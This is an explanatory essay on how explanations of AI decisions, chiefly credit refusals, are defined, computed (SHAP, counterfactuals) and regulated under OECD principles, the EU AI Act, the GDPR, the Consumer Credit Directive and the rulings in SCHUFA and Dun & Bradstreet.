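# Standards and policy for trustworthy AI explanations: what has been proposed and how it could be enforced

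## What AI explanations are and who needs them

An AI explanation is an account, addressed to a particular person, of why an AI system produced a given output or how it generally behaves. Banks, insurers, employers and public authorities use AI systems to score and sort people. The more complex systems combine their inputs in so many interacting steps that nobody can tell why they produced a result by inspecting the model. Lawmakers have responded with rules requiring organisations to explain automated decisions, and computer scientists have developed methods to calculate such explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) observed that engineers had mostly wanted explanations for debugging, while legal scholars wanted to know whether a decision was lawful and how someone could contest it.

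Researchers have no agreed definition of an explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four existing definitions and merges them into one, in which an explanation is information that helps somebody understand something in a given context and for a given goal. The audience and the goal matter most for anyone drafting a rule. A text that helps a bank's engineer may be useless to the bank's customer, so a rule that requires "an explanation" without naming the reader or the purpose leaves unclear what would satisfy it.

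### A refused loan and its four readers

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who applies for a loan with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her current account. The bank's automated system turns her down. The bank writes that her balance is too low and suggests that she raise it to $14,000 before she applies again.

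Wachter and colleagues list three things that a person may want from an explanation of a bank's decision about her: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a different result next time. Changing one's circumstances to get a different decision is called recourse, and it takes the bank's model as given. Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision as wrong and have it corrected, and the challenge can extend to the model itself.

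The loan officer sees the same result, but has to answer the applicant's questions and may have to decide whether to follow the score at all. It therefore helps the officer to have a sense of how far to rely on the score for this applicant.

The bank's model validator checks the model independently of the people who built it. The validator wants to know whether the method is sound and how the model behaves when conditions change, so one refusal is only a single data point. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

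Finally, the regulator has to establish whether the bank is obeying the law. According to *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report from the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, regulators need traceable documentation and measures of fairness, whereas consumers need short, plain reasons they can act on. The CFA Institute compiled this list by matching needs to job responsibilities, so it is a reasonable guide to what each reader ought to want but weaker evidence of what helps them.

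### Three distinctions

Transparency is the wider disclosure of facts about an AI system: that it exists, what it is for, what data it uses, how well it performs and where it fails. A bank could publish all of that without telling the applicant why it refused her. It could also explain the refusal without revealing its model. Wachter and colleagues proposed their kind of explanation partly for this reason, since keeping the model secret protects trade secrets and makes the system harder to game.

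Explanations also differ in whether they cover one decision or the whole system. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) call these local and global explanations in *Managing explanations*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements. They write that customers who have received a credit decision mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators mostly want global ones. A validator who read a thousand correct letters to individual applicants still would not know what the model will do with the next applicant.

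Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model, such as a short scorecard or a small decision tree, is simple enough for people to read its actual reasoning from its structure. When nobody can read a model directly, a separate method has to compute an explanation afterward, called a post-hoc explanation. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model actually does. Fidelity is hardly in question for a scorecard, because the model is its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation may match the model well or badly, and Sheh and Monteath (2026) warn in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that the person who receives it may be unable to tell which.

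The vocabulary of AI explanation is unsettled, which causes confusion in policy documents. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so. They note that NIST, the US standards agency, uses the two words the other way round.

### Feature attribution, with numbers

Feature attribution is a type of post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. SHAP works on models of any complexity, but its arithmetic is easiest to follow in a simple one.

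Suppose the bank uses a scorecard with two inputs. Everyone starts with 200 points, gets 4 points for every $1,000 of income and 10 points for every $1,000 in the account, and needs 540 points for a loan. The applicant scores 200 + 200 + 40 = 440. Suppose too that the average applicant earns $60,000 and holds $12,000, which makes the average score 560. For a model of this additive kind, if the inputs are independent of one another, the SHAP value of an input is its weight times the distance between the applicant's figure and the average figure. Her income contributes 4 × (50 − 60) = −40 points and her balance 10 × (4 − 12) = −80. The three numbers add up to her score:

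440 = 560 − 40 − 80

This holds for every SHAP explanation. The output equals the average output plus the sum of the feature contributions:

f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

Here f(x) is the model's output for the person, E[f(X)] is the average output, and each φ is the contribution of one of the d inputs. Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy.

In most models the inputs interact, so the contribution assigned to each one depends on the order in which they are learned. Suppose a different bank uses a more complicated model that also has an average score of 560 and also gives her 440. Someone who knows nothing about her expects 560. If they learn her income first, they expect 530, and learning her balance then lowers that to 440, so income accounts for −30 and balance for −90. If they learn her balance first, the expectation might go from 560 to 490 and then to 440, so balance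 accounts for −70 and income for −50. SHAP averages each input's contribution over all possible orders, which gives −40 for income and −80 for balance.

The averaging comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee showed that it is the only additive attribution that adds up correctly, gives nothing to an absent input, and never lowers an input's number when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before. This result does not make the numbers easy to use. The two banks would send her identical figures even though their models differ. She also can't learn from the figures how to get the loan. If she raised her balance to the average of $12,000, she would remove the whole −80 and reach 520 at the first bank, still 20 points short, because SHAP measures her distance from the average applicant, not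 from the cut-off.

### Counterfactual explanation, with the same numbers

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. They describe the ideal counterfactual as one that changes the inputs as little as possible.

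On the scorecard above, the applicant is 100 points short. Another $10,000 in savings would close the gap exactly, so the bank advises her to have $14,000 in her account. Under the same model, she could also close it with $25,000 more income, or with $5,000 more income and $8,000 more savings. Saving $10,000 is the smallest change in total dollars, but it may not be the easiest for someone about to change jobs. Wachter and colleagues therefore often prefer to give several different counterfactuals, chosen according to what the person can change, rather than a single "closest" one.

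Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that counterfactuals may suit lay readers better than technical accounts do. Counterfactuals are easier to act on, but it is also easy to read too much into them. Günther and colleagues imagine the applicant saving $5,000 a year, so that she reaches the target at 34. She assumes that having more than $14,000 would also be fine and that being two years older will not matter. Both assumptions hold for the scorecard, but either could be wrong for a complex model, and she cannot tell from the bank's letter which kind of model it uses.

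### What makes an explanation trustworthy

People who call for "trustworthy" explanations can mean several things. They may want an explanation to have high fidelity, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model behaves. They may want it to be stable, so that it stays the same, or stays valid, when the inputs change slightly. Similar applicants then get similar advice, and the advice still holds after an applicant has spent two years saving. They may also want the explanation to be understandable to its reader and useful for recourse or for contesting the decision.

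These aims conflict, starting with accuracy and understanding. Sheh and Monteath point out that printing every weight and activation of a neural network would describe exactly how it works but help no one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at a time. An explanation short enough for the applicant to understand will leave out part of a complex model. How much it can acceptably leave out depends on the reader. Sheh and Monteath would accept a plausible story instead of the true one when a household robot has surprised its owner, but not in a compliance check.

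An explanation can also offer recourse without helping someone contest the decision. Suppose the applicant earns $75,000 but the bank has recorded $50,000 by mistake. With the correct income, she would score 540 and get the loan. The letter about her balance is still a correct counterfactual, but if she follows it, she will save $10,000 while the error stays in her file. A list of SHAP values would at least have shown her that income had lowered her score.

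Stability and recourse can conflict. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that for some models no attribution method can both change smoothly with the inputs and always point the user towards a change that works. The result also covers counterfactuals, because the difference between the actual and suggested inputs can be treated as an attribution, with one number per input. One of their examples is a website that rejects profile photos with too little contrast between the person and the background, a problem one of the three had when applying for a Dutch railway card.

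Suppose the site accepts a photo only if the background and the person differ in brightness by at least 3 units, and the user can lighten or darken the background by up to 4. Let x be the background's brightness minus the person's. At x = 2 only lightening the background works, and at x = −2 only darkening it works. Between −1 and 1, either works. If the advice is a number, negative for "darken" and positive for "lighten", and it has to change smoothly with x, it must be zero somewhere between −1 and 1. At that point the advice is to leave the background alone, even though either change would make the photo acceptable. Fokkema and colleagues ran SHAP and several other attribution methods on one such rejected photo, and every method returned a flat map that gave no usable advice.

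The conflict that the theorem describes does not arise in a linear scorecard, because the same changes improve everyone's score. Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most models more complex than that, including decision trees and neural networks, and they would give up stability first where the purpose is recourse. Offering the user several options instead of one may soften the conflict. Some models could not meet a rule that required every explanation to be both stable and useful for recourse, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which property takes priority or restrict which models may be used.

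### From principle to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between providers and deployers, which are defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activity. A bank that buys its scoring software is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own for its own use is both a provider and a deployer. The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, meaning those in certain listed categories. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page confirms that these categories include credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages, even when a credit agency runs the system and passes the score to a lender. A system that only handles complaints after a refusal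 falls outside the credit-scoring category, provided it does not assess creditworthiness.

Rules on explanation typically begin as principles. Under the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, people affected by an AI system should be able to understand how it reached its result, through information that is easy to follow. These principles are not binding and don't define "easy". Laws impose duties on specific parties. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and a separate article gives affected people, such as loan applicants, a right to an explanation from the deployer. Other laws in Europe and the United States impose different duties.

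The Act leaves open what a provider has to build or measure, and technical standards are meant to specify it. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning its product is legally assumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act, and they can enforce a measurable requirement more easily than a general one. Günther and colleagues report that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still drafting the standards. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

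## From principles to requirements that can be checked

Governments agreed that people should be able to understand AI decisions well before anyone had settled how to check an explanation. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, have endorsed them.

Principle 1.3 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls on organisations to give people "meaningful information" that suits the context and keeps up with the technology. This information should let people understand in general what AI systems can do, know when they are dealing with one, understand an output that affects them, and challenge an output that harms them. To help people understand an output, organisations should give "plain and easy-to-understand information"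 about the data, factors, processes or logic behind it, but only "where feasible and useful". That exception does not apply to the information people need to challenge an output.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in the same year. The group called for "explicability", which *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) summarises as people being able to find out what a system can do, what it is for, and how and why it reaches its decisions. The group wanted explanations to suit the reader's expertise and said the need for them depended on the level of risk.

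UNESCO's member states followed in November 2021. The preamble to the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) refers to "the need for transparency and understandability of the workings of algorithms". States apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and UNESCO expects them to write the text's principles into law where necessary.

In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm*, 2026), Duha Ali calls the OECD and UNESCO texts soft law that nobody can enforce directly against a private company. For example, an applicant could not sue her bank for ignoring principle 1.3. Ali asks how much of their content is already enforceable by other routes, such as existing statutes and judge-made doctrine.

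### Seven things a rule has to settle

Principle 1.3 lacks legal force, but even if a parliament copied it into a statute, an inspector sent to a bank would not know what to look for. The rule would have to specify seven things before the inspector could check compliance.

| What the rule must settle | The drafter's question | What OECD principle 1.3 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event creates the duty, and by when? | An output that affects someone; no deadline |
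| Who owes it | Which organisation must act? | "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in the system's lifecycle |
| Who receives it | Who is the reader? | People affected, and people adversely affected |
| Content | What must the explanation contain? | Data sources, factors, processes "and/or" logic |
| Quality test | How does anyone tell a good one from a bad one? | "Meaningful", "plain" and "easy-to-understand", with no test |
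| Evidence | What must the organisation keep? | Nothing here; traceability comes under a separate principle on accountability |
| Breach | What happens if the organisation fails? | Nothing |

The principle is clearer about who the explanation is for than about what it must contain or who must give it. The words "and/or" let a bank choose which kinds of information to give, so it could tell the applicant only that it looked at her income and her current account, which is information about data sources. The duty falls on "AI actors", a term that covers both the agency that built the score and the bank that used it, so each could refer her to the other.

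Binding laws can have similar gaps. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a statute can create a duty but leave later rules to define how it works, while voluntary guidance may describe a practice in more detail but carry no penalty. A rule on explanations needs both legal force and requirements that can be checked.

### A rule for the refused loan

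Suppose a legislator wants to turn the OECD's wording about understanding an output into a rule for lenders, with the applicant from the previous section as the test case. The figures in the rule are illustrative.

The rule applies whenever a bank refuses a consumer loan and an automated score contributed to the refusal. The bank has 14 days to send its explanation. The word "contributed" is deliberate, because if the rule covered only fully automated refusals, a bank could avoid it by having a loan officer confirm each one with a click.

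The bank owes the explanation, even if it bought the score from someone else. But as Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. The legislator therefore also requires the supplier to give the bank the inputs, the model version and a means of rerunning the score. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights gives another reason to place a duty on the supplier. It found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm.

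The letter is written for the applicant, but the rule should require that an average applicant could understand it. Otherwise the bank would have to prove that this particular applicant understood it.

The rule requires the explanation to include the figures about the applicant that the model used, the inputs that lowered her score most, and at least one change that would have led to approval. The list of figures supports contestability because it would let her spot a wrongly recorded income, which advice about her savings cannot reveal.

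For the quality test, a regulator could draw 500 refusals at random, make each suggested change to the stored inputs and run them through the stored model. Every case should result in an approval. The applicant's letter passes because a balance of $14,000 brings her exactly to the pass mark on her bank's scorecard.

A bank could also pass the test with safe but useless advice, such as telling her to save up $50,000. The rule therefore also needs to limit the suggested change to at most 5% more than the smallest change of that kind that works. She needs $10,000 more in her account, so the bank may suggest up to $10,500 more, or a balance of $14,500. To test whether the letters are plain, the regulator could give a sample of them to 100 members of the public and ask what the applicant should change and by how much. At least 90 should answer correctly.

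The rerun uses the model itself, so it works regardless of how the bank computed its advice. This helps because the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, doubts that post-hoc explanations can be used reliably in assessments and consumer protection. The list of inputs that lowered her score most is harder to test. A regulator can read the correct list directly from a scorecard, but for a complex model there may be no agreed correct list to compare the bank's with.

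The bank must keep the inputs, the model version, the letter and its date for as long as the applicant can complain. Without the model version, nobody could repeat the test after the bank's next software update.

Finally, the rule needs consequences. If a letter fails, the bank must correct it and reconsider the application. If more than a set share of the sample fails, the regulator can fine the bank and order it to check every refusal from that period. Reconsideration helps the applicant, who gets nothing from a fine paid to the state. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Japan's 2025 AI law instead relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, without penalties for private firms.

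One phrase from the OECD has grown into a page of rules, and the page covers only loans.

### What governments had written by 2023

Nannini and colleagues examined how far policymakers in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had got with this work. They collected official documents on AI from 2018 to February 2023. Their main list, which they call non-exhaustive, names 32 documents, 12 from the EU and 10 each from the US and the UK. They sorted these into communications (such as strategies), reports and regulations, and listed technical standards separately. Only seven of the 32 were regulations, and four of those were still drafts or proposals.

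The researchers first did a thematic analysis of the documents, comparing what governments in the three jurisdictions meant by explainability and related ideas such as transparency and trustworthiness. They then did a gap analysis, in which they compared those themes with research on algorithms, ethics and how people use explanations, and looked for where policy and research did not match.

They found that many policy documents called for explainability without specifying who needed it, for what purpose or in what form. Even "end-user" was ambiguous, since it could mean the loan officer who uses the system or anyone who reads the explanation, including the applicant. Governments treated explanations mainly as a way to manage risk and oversee AI, and much less as something affected people were entitled to.

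In September 2022 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed adding to the AI Act a right to an explanation covering the decision procedure, its main parameters and the related input data. The text that member states' representatives presented that November did not include this right. Nannini and colleagues concluded that the amendments had moved the emphasis from explanations for users to traceability and oversight. They also objected that the draft of Article 13, on transparency towards deployers, let providers choose the design, so an uninterested provider could pick whatever was easiest.

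They also criticized the research. Explanation methods often had low fidelity, failed under small disturbances and gave inconsistent results, and researchers had no agreed way to measure how good an explanation was. They thought nobody could yet have written a complete standard for explainability, even if policymakers had been willing to adopt one.

Nannini and colleagues base their findings on an expert reading of the documents and do not count how many failed on each point. Their study therefore supports saying that documents often failed, but not giving a percentage. Because they chose AI policies from 2018 onwards, they also left out older law, such as the US duty on creditors to give reasons for refusing credit. That duty comes closer to a checkable requirement than most of the documents on their list.

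### Which gaps have closed

The EU has since closed several of these gaps. The final AI Act, unlike the text of November 2022, includes a right to an explanation. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay, describes two further changes. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, as entitling people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. From 20 November 2026, a revised Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for an explanation when a credit assessment involved automated processing. For a refused loan in the EU, the law now specifies who must give an explanation and to whom, and partly specifies what it must contain.

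Prabhakar and colleagues report that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI statute, that NIST's risk framework remains voluntary, and that many of the binding rules for specific uses come from the states. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the legal landscape in September 2026 as "patchy and confused", with no single body to co-ordinate AI regulation.

There is still no settled test anywhere for the quality of an explanation. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) worked out which properties explanations would need under several areas of mainly European law, including data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company managers. The properties differed from area to area. Existing methods did not fully meet any area's requirements, and they fell furthest short on fidelity and on estimating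 how confident one can be in an explanation.

In 2026, three of the same researchers, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, systematically reviewed the academic literature that tries to connect law with explainable AI. According to the blog SmarterArticles, they found that most of it fails to make the connection. A blog's summary is a weak basis for judging a systematic review, but the result agrees with Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), who find that most research on explanation methods concentrates on technical metrics rather than regulatory compliance. A legislator looking for a ready-made quality test in that literature would have trouble finding one.

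### The British guidance as a middle way

Britain was early to publish detailed guidance, which falls between a principle and a binding rule. In 2020, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. Nannini and colleagues call it the first comprehensive technical report on AI explainability from any government. It has separate parts for compliance teams, technical teams and management.

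The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation. For the refused applicant, a rationale explanation gives the reasons for the refusal, and a data explanation covers which data the bank used and how. A responsibility explanation identifies who was involved and whom she can ask for a human review. The other three describe what the bank did to make its system fair, to keep it accurate and secure, and to consider its impact on people. Only the rationale and data explanations explain her own refusal. The other four are closer to transparency, though knowing whom to contact may be the most useful part of the letter if she wants to contest the decision.

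The ICO's *Policies and procedures* page lists 13 matters that an organisation's policy should cover to put the guidance into practice, from the policy's objective to staff training, and adds a procedure for eight of them. The policy should have an owner, and a written procedure should set out what that person checks and how often. Another procedure covers how staff extract the reasons from the model, for instance with a feature attribution tool or counterfactuals, and a further one covers how they put technical terms into plain language. The organisation should record each explanation with a reference number, a time stamp and a link, and keep an audit trail that others can inspect.

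Measured against the seven items, this is a significant advance on the principles. The ICO states that an organisation remains responsible for decisions made with a system it bought, and must make sure that the vendor has taken the necessary steps. It is equally clear about the reader and the records. But each organisation still sets its own quality test, so the bank could write a thorough procedure for plain language, follow it exactly and still send letters that readers don't understand.

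The guidance also adds no penalty of its own. The ICO calls its list "only a guide" and lets organisations leave out policies that they feel do not apply to them. The bank must still comply with data protection law, which the ICO enforces, but skipping one of the 13 policies does not in itself breach that law.

That law has also changed since 2020. The Data (Use and Access) Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, and all its data protection provisions are now in force, according to a notice on the ICO's page. The procedures below the notice do not mention the Act, so a bank that follows them must work out itself whether they still match its legal duties.

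### Is vagueness defensible?

The OECD and UNESCO knew that their principles were general. The OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time in a rapidly evolving field". UNESCO declined to give a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology.

One reason is that context varies. Fresz and colleagues found in 2024 that the properties an explanation needs differ from one area of law to the next. This justifies not writing a single detailed rule for loans, medical scans and household robots, but it does not explain why two banks that refuse the same applicant for the same loan should each decide what counts as a plain explanation.

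The argument from technology applies mainly to rules that specify a method. A rule that required SHAP values, for example, would become outdated. The rerun test for the loan doesn't specify a method, so a regulator could apply it to a scorecard today and to a quite different model in ten years. The regulator would need to adjust the test for a system that gives different answers to the same input, perhaps by requiring approval in most of 20 runs, but could still use it.

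Consensus is the most convincing of the three. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities advised on the OECD's text, and dozens of governments then had to accept it. They were unlikely to agree on a specific figure such as a 5% tolerance. Without the general wording there might have been no common text, and legislators would have had less to build on.

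However, critics say that vague wording lets each firm define its own compliance. Nannini and colleagues warn of "ethics-washing", in which a firm publishes vague explanations of its system that do not help the people affected to act. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that talk of explainable AI is so common that it is often the only ground for claiming legal compliance, although the methods mostly serve technical staff. Neither work measures how many firms behave this way, but a firm that sets its own test has a clear incentive to choose one it will pass.

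The charge is persuasive against a law that only states the principle, but much less so against the principle itself, which the OECD and UNESCO addressed to governments as well as firms. Nannini and colleagues ask for policies that can adapt to change but are specific enough to enforce. The seven items suggest which parts of a policy should stay adaptable and which can be fixed. Content and quality tests depend on the sector and may need revising every few years. Who owes the explanation, what records they keep and what happens if they fail depend far less on the state of the technology, and a legislator can settle them now. If the law required banks to keep the inputs and model version for every refusal, a regulator that agreed on a pass mark in 2030 could still apply it to loans that banks refuse today.

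## The right to request an explanation

In the European Union, someone who is refused a loan can request an explanation under three laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the revised Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. Under each law, the applicant must invoke the right herself. The laws differ in which decisions they cover, who must provide the explanation and what it must contain.

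### Three rights for one refusal

The GDPR right combines two articles. Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects for a person or affect her to a similar degree. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with her, where EU or national law authorises it, or where she has explicitly consented. Even then she must be able to bring in a human, give her point of view and contest the decision. If she asks, Article 15(1)(h) requires the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data, to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

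The revised Consumer Credit Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), has a lower threshold. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Consumers can ask the creditor for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the refusal. The creditor has to tell them about these rights, as Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* notes. The directive's preamble adds that the explanation should cover the main variables, and that a review need not lead to a loan.

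*Consumer Credit Directive 2.0* (Huertas, 2024) reports that member states had until 20 November 2025 to put the directive into national law, and that the rules apply from 20 November 2026. The directive does not cover mortgages.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the decision's main elements.

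| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment involving automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a listed high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Who must answer | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The creditor | The deployer |
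| Content | The logic involved, the significance and the likely consequences | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Human review | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026, through national law | Formally 2 August 2026, with little practical effect so far |

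If the bank's scorecard automatically rejects everyone below 540 points, both the GDPR right and the directive apply to the refusal. If a loan officer weighs the whole file and often departs from the score, the GDPR right probably doesn't apply, but the directive still does. If the applicant wanted a mortgage, the directive doesn't apply either, and only Article 86 could entitle her to an explanation.

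Commentators disagree about how much Article 86 adds. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the blog post *Right to explanation* finds no significant difference in scope between Article 86 and the GDPR. *Déjà vu?*, an article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, concludes that Article 86 adds complementary protection. The mortgage example supports the second view, because a human decision that relies partly on a score can fall under Article 86 without being solely automated.

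### The dispute over the GDPR

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it gave people only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, and they help to interpret it but are not binding by themselves. An earlier draft had included a right to have individual decisions explained, and the three scholars thought legislators had left it out on purpose. On their reading, the bank would have to tell the applicant that it scores income and savings, but not why she scored 440 points.

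Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" already amounted to a right to an explanation. They wanted to interpret the phrase by its function, so that the information would at least enable people to exercise their other rights under the GDPR and human rights law. One of those is the right to contest an automated decision, and an applicant who knows only how the system works in general has little basis for doing so.

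The two sides therefore disagreed about method as much as wording. Wachter and her colleagues gave weight to the drafting history and to the difference between recitals and articles, whereas Selbst and Powles started from what the right was for. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) eventually reasoned from the right's purpose too, but it first had to decide whether a credit score counts as a decision.

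### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its business customers made the actual decisions.

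OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the CJEU considered whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it had legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. For the effects, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. It held that an agency takes an automated decision when it produces a score on which another business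 "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The judges also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not owe OQ any information about its logic, because it would not have decided anything. The lender might owe her that information but generally would not have it.

Because such a score is an automated decision, the ruling also means that an agency may produce it only under one of the exceptions in Article 22. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether the German statute on credit scoring validly authorises such scores, and noted that court's serious doubts that it does.

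The judges set no percentage for "draws strongly", so its meaning is open to argument. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores resembles the one in the case. A bank that lends to a third of them after checking their payslips could reasonably argue that the score does not determine the outcome. If that argument succeeded, its customers would have to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive.

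The ruling also did not settle what an agency must explain. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, the Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had wanted explanations to cover both the overall weight of each factor and the reasons for the individual result.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose more because of a trade secret.

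In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency, finding that CK could not tell from its answer how it had arrived at her score. The agency had told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The judgment became final, but the agency supplied nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, refused to act because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK then sued to have the judgment enforced.

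The Vienna administrative court now had to specify what the agency should hand over, and it appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check these details. The court had reason to want a check, because the information sent to CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the agency's assessment had kept her from getting a €10 contract.

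The CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. It began by comparing language versions of the GDPR. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions use words that convey importance. The court decided that these meanings complement one another. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the court included both in its own definition.

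The judges then considered the purpose of Article 15(1)(h). A person has the right to contest an automated decision, but cannot use it properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The judges concluded that the article gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result in her case. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data, in a form that is concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. This was close to what Selbst and Powles had argued in 2017.

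By the same reasoning, the CJEU held that handing over the algorithm is not enough. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is concise and intelligible enough to help a layperson understand or contest a decision. The court also held that a controller has the same duty to explain however complex its model is.

The judges left the form of the explanation to the Vienna court, but suggested it might be enough for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is roughly a counterfactual explanation. The Court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that national courts decide the dispute itself, but that the Court's interpretation also binds other national courts facing a similar issue.

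The bank in the running example could probably meet this standard with a short letter telling the applicant the income and balance it had used, her score, the pass mark, and that another $10,000 in her account would have been enough. The bank's formula might even be intelligible if printed in full, since it is short and the judges objected to complex ones. A list of SHAP values alone would be riskier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Edwards and Veale's 2017 point that an accurate feature attribution can still fail as an explanation, because it doesn't help the reader challenge the decision or correct an error.

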